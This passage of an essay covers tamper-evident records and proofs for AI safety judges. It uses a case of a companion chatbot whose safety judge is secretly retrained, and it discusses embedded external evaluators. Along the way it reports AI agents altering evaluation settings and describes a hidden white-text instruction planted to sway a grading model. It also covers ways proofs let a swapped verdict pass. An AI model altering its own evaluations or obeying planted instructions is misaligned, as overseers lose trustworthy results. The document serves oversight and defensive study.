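Sable can now produce such a proof for a model with tens of billions of parameters in a minute and a half, so several papers from earlier in 2026 are out of date in describing these proofs as out of reach. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) calls them infeasible for large models, as does *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), which cites zkLLM's time of about 15 minutes. Bicakci calls them "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. Proving still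 takes 41 to 50 times as much computing as running the model with Sable, and 72 to 94 times as much with FlashProve. That is a good reason not to prove every verdict of a cheap chatbot, but it is practical for an audit or a lawsuit.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof identifies the judge only by its commitment, so the company could commit to J2, call the commitment "J" and produce valid proofs for every verdict. With Sable, anyone could expose this by computing the commitment from the laboratory's published copy of J and comparing it with the company's. FlashProve mixes random values into its commitment to hide the weights, so an outsider can't make the same comparison without the company's help.

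Secrecy therefore makes it harder to catch a false claim about which judge was used. But Sable is a poor choice for a private judge like J2, because its proofs leak information about the weights. Solberg warns that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, and recommends the current version of Sable for open models and for auditors who can handle large files. The proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes.

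An investigator often doesn't need a proof for a published judge such as J, because running J again takes far less computation than proving its verdict. Proofs are most useful when the judge is secret, as J2 was, or when the person checking lacks the resources to run it.

The whole-number version can also differ from the judge that a company would otherwise use. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On two Qwen3 models, accuracy on tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed within 1.7 points. Even small differences could matter for a reply scoring near the cut-off. The company would have to filter with the whole-number version from the start, or the proof would be about a judge it hadn't used.

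These systems prove that a model wrote a given text, but J2 returns a number. Proving a score should need only a different last step, since the scoring layer is tiny compared with the rest of the model. For a classifier that answers in one word, FlashProve's default setting may be enough, because it proves a single token. A judge that writes out its reasoning needs a proof of the whole text. Solberg points out that FlashProve would accept a reply that someone had cut short as a valid one. A verdict at the end of the reply might therefore be missing.

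FlashProve-Next has a more serious weakness for judges that write at length. At its default settings, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in a response and still pass. That limit is reasonable for detecting a provider that runs a cheaper model to save money, but it doesn't protect a judge's verdict. If a judge writes 299 tokens of reasoning and then the word "unsafe", changing that word to "safe" alters only one token in 300. Song says the system isn't meant to catch small changes to the output. The limit is adjustable, but even the strictest setting for which Song gives costs allows changes to just under 10% of the tokens.

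Checks that need less computation have similar gaps. Anchuri and colleagues have the provider commit to all of the model's internal values, then check a few random paths from the output back to the input. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the method is not zero-knowledge. They aim to catch a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the declared model's. J2 gives the same verdict as J most of the time, so it's uncertain whether the method would catch J2.

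*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) keeps a model's weights hidden and proves each layer separately, so many machines can share the work. Wang intends it for audits and high-stakes decisions where a few minutes of proving is acceptable. But the measured proofs cover only parts of very small models, and the figures for a complete GPT-2 are projections.

### Proving a verdict after an injury

A company can wait to prove its judge's verdict until someone asks for a proof. Suppose the companion company had published a commitment to J2 before the woman's conversation and stored the exact text that J2 read. After the injury, a court could ask for a proof of that one verdict, which would cost a few cents. The proof would show that J2 passes the harmful reply, and the company wouldn't have to reveal J2's weights to the family.

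The proof would not show that the company had run J2 that evening. As Song explains, such a proof shows that the provider holds a valid calculation, not which machine performed it or when. The company could have used no filter at all and proved J2's verdict later. To rule this out, the family would also need an entry from that evening in an append-only log whose latest hash an outsider had kept. (Whether companies should have to keep such logs is a separate question.)

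Proofs can also cover retraining. Xia and colleagues describe VeriLoRA, a system that proves that a developer carried out each step of fine-tuning on the committed data and weights. It works with low-rank adaptation, a method that produces an adapter instead of a full set of new weights. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, one step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

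If the company had retrained J this way in 300 steps of similar size, it could have proved J2's origin in 10 to 21 hours on one GPU. An investigator could then confirm that J2 came from training J on those 20,000 comparisons, without taking the company's word for it. The proof would take a lot of computation compared with the retraining, but the company would need to produce only one for each new version of its judge.

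## Whether safety judgments should be tamper-evident

Companies can now prove which judge they used, but few will do so unless someone requires it. The proposal is that anyone who relies on a safety verdict should be able to check which judge gave it, under which written policy, and whether anyone has changed either.

The sensible baseline for measuring changes is the version that the firm itself declared. The companion company would still be free to retrain J, but before using the retrained version, J2, it would have to publish hashes of J2 and of the policy it applied (for a scalar judge, mainly the cut-off), then link later verdicts to those hashes. This would make the verdicts tamper-evident, which means that others, such as a customer, a regulator or an expert working for a court, could detect an alteration afterwards even though nothing prevented it.

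### The case for requiring evidence

The argument for tamper-evidence starts from people's reliance on verdicts they can't rerun. Anyone who read "97% of replies rated safe by J" could download J, but not J2 or the test conversations. Companies can be in the same position. Anthropic gives the example of a service that routes requests to AI models and secretly substitutes a different model to save money. If the companion company had rented its judge through such a service, it might not have known which judge it was using. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its own AI agents had changed evaluation settings, so even a firm that runs its own tests may need to check them.

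Retraining is also cheap and leaves no visible mark. Thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). J2 is the same size as J and returns the same kind of number. Anyone with both files could tell them apart by their hashes, but the woman's family had neither file.

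The last premise is that courts need evidence to decide who is liable. This evidence matters less to the injured woman than to the laboratory, because under EU law the company is liable for a defective chatbot whichever judge it used. If the company had deleted J2 and kept only records that named "J", the laboratory could rerun J on the conversation, but it would struggle to show what had replaced J. A deployer that bought a retrained judge from another firm would also need evidence if it wanted that firm to share the cost.

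Under a long-standing principle in computer security, a system that can't prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) traces this principle to the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder and applies it to AI agents. It also suits published judges well, since their providers can't stop anyone from retraining them.

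### Objections and replies

An authentic verdict can still be wrong. A perfect record would have confirmed that J2 approved the harmful reply, but it would not have prevented the woman's illness. Customers might also take "verified judge" to mean "safe chatbot". Bicakci, who proposes signed records for AI that scores grant proposals, therefore recommends adding model audits, bias analyses and human reviewers.

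Records can still help explain a wrong verdict. In Bicakci's example, a grant applicant hides an instruction to the model in white text. The agency's software cleans the proposal before the model reads it and adds a report of anything suspicious to the signed record. Someone could use the same trick on a safety judge, and an investigator who knew only the judge's hash would miss it.

Another problem is that harmless updates also change the hash. A company that updated its judge weekly would set off 52 alarms a year, and people would soon ignore them. It would be better to raise an alarm only for undeclared changes. For a declared change, the company would sign the new version and a short change record, including how many test verdicts had flipped. People could then focus on updates that flipped many verdicts, such as J2, which flipped 220. A fixed test can miss changes in areas it doesn't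 cover, so zero flips wouldn't prove that an update was harmless.

Signing each version of a judge would cost a small developer almost nothing, and logging its verdicts is also cheap. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proposes log entries of a fixed size and reports that creating them adds little overhead. With eight 32-byte fields and a 64-byte signature, an entry would take 320 bytes, so a chatbot that sends a million replies a day would add about 117 gigabytes a year. The paper's main security proof assumes that the attacker doesn't have the signing key. The companion company would have it, so an outsider would still need to keep the log's latest hash. Cryptographic proofs cost far more, but a small firm would need one only when a court or regulator asked.

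Privacy may be a bigger problem than cost. The log is useful only if someone keeps the conversations, and people tell companion chatbots intimate things. The company could log only a hash of each exchange, combined with a random value so that nobody could guess the text. The customer's app would store the text and the random value. After an injury, the woman could produce her copy, and an expert could check it against the log. If she had deleted it and the company had no copy either, the log entry would be nearly useless.

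Companies also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help people game the judge. This is a weak objection to identifying the judge by its hash, which reveals neither the weights nor the training data. It is a stronger objection to publishing the policy, because people could then write text that just passes it. But if the company publishes only a hash of the policy, customers can tell whether the policy has changed but not what it allows. A reasonable compromise is to publish the hash and show the policy itself to an auditor, as in Bicakci's design, though customers would then have to trust the auditor.

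The objection about values is harder to answer. If J counts as the original and J2 as the altered copy, the laboratory's values become the default, and everyone else has to justify departing from them. A support forum for people who self-harm might have excellent reasons to retrain J, and it shouldn't have to defend itself against a charge of tampering. Measuring changes against the forum's own declared version removes most of this problem. The forum would have to disclose that its judge was retrained from J, but it wouldn't need the laboratory's approval. The laboratory should also have to declare who chose J's values, since those were choices too. The objection would become serious again if regulators or app stores accepted only judges on an approved list.

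### Which verdicts need evidence most

The case for evidence is strongest when strangers rely on a verdict and the company gains from a good one. The three uses of a judge differ a lot in this respect:

| Use of the judge | Who relies on its verdicts | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Published score or regulatory filing | Customers, business buyers and regulators | A signed result that identifies the judge, policy, cut-off and test set, which an outsider can check |
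| Live filter | The user, and later perhaps a court | A log entry for every verdict, with a proof only on request |
| Private training signal | The company itself | The hash of every judge used, with the files kept for investigators |

Published scores should be made tamper-evident first. The companion company had a reason to prefer a generous judge, and readers of its advertisement could not check the score. Proving a published score is also cheap because a company grades its test conversations only once. At the earlier estimate of 1.6 cents per verdict, proving a score on 1,000 conversations would cost $16.

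Regulatory filings raise the same problem. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires companion chatbot operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. An operator that retrained its safety classifier to flag fewer messages would probably report fewer referrals, and the state might think the operator's users were doing better.

A live filter protects one person at a time, and it issues far too many verdicts to prove each one. The company should log each verdict as it happens and keep the log for as long as an injured person can sue.

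Training on J2 instead of J made the harmful reply much more common, so training signals arguably need more evidence than any other judgments. Signing every score would still add little, because outsiders don't read those scores and can test the finished chatbot directly. If the company keeps J2 and the comparisons it used, an investigator can rerun the judge and find out what it rewarded. The main danger is that the company deletes the files or never discloses J2, so it should have to keep the files and declare every judge it trains on.

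### What the law already requires

No general law seems to require tamper-evident verdicts from AI judges. The EU's AI Act comes fairly close for high-risk systems, which must automatically record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. But the Act doesn't require logs to identify the exact judge behind a verdict or to reveal later alterations. It does require high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who try to alter them, but in the running case, the company that kept the log would have the best reason to alter it.

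These duties haven't begun yet and wouldn't cover the companion chatbot anyway. Even if they did, the company might lawfully delete the logs after six months, while the woman has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive.

US drug regulation is stricter about altered records. The Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic records, known as Part 11, require secure, time-stamped audit trails showing who created, changed or deleted an entry, and a change must not hide the earlier entry. Kao designed the fixed-size log entries for regulated work such as clinical trials. A similar rule for AI judges would also need to require that each record identify the judge that gave the verdict, because even an unaltered record is of limited use without that information.

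### Judges that resist retraining

Preventing unwanted changes would be better than detecting them, if it worked. Researchers have tried to train models so that later training can't easily remove their safeguards. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open models in nine ways, trying 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 is a full and convincing answer. They considered only attacks that left a model with at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 after the worst of these attacks, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

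Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from earlier studies. Researchers who develop a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but when other teams attack such defences, even the best fail after several hundred training steps. At 64 comparisons per step, the companion company's 20,000 comparisons would take 313 steps, which is in that range.

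Both sets of results concern models that answer questions, so a judge might resist retraining better or worse than they do. A defence might also work better against the companion company than against an attacker, because the company wasn't trying to change J's medical verdicts. But Casper and colleagues report that the methods able to survive repeated retraining tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. Another method, removing dangerous material from the original training data, works better for scientific knowledge than for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. A judge's values are more like a tendency, and a safety judge also has to know what dangerous material looks like to recognise it.

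A judge that resisted retraining would most hurt people with legitimate reasons to modify it. The self-harm forum couldn't adapt J to its needs, and a hospital that found a medical error in J couldn't correct it. Nobody could train away the laboratory's values, so they would no longer be just a default. An ideal judge would let people change its tone but protect its medical verdicts, though the laboratory would have to predict which verdicts needed protection.

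Tamper-evident records could reveal that a company had moved J's cut-off or reversed its scores, which even a perfect defence against retraining wouldn't prevent.

### Inspection by people

The other alternative is to let outsiders look inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can redact narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

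These terms were soon tested. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A UK parliamentary committee asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

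OpenAI's programme gives evaluators less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's work is the most relevant to judges, because it will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and reward hacking in its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will stay for four months and may publicly explain the limits of its work.

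In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale criticises the assessors' narrow access, saying that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for such assessments and it expects to deepen them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but considers it weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

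Inspectors can judge things that a hash can't verify, such as whether a policy is sensible or whether a company chose only flattering tests. Von Arx points out that employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. But the public has to take the inspectors' word for what they saw. There are also too few inspectors to visit everyone who retrains a judge, so a small companion chatbot company would probably never be inspected.

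Companies could combine the two methods. An inspector could publish a hash of the full report and of each piece of evidence behind it, including whatever the company redacts. If METR had done this and Anthropic later gave the full report to Byrne's committee, the committee could confirm that it exactly matched the version METR wrote.
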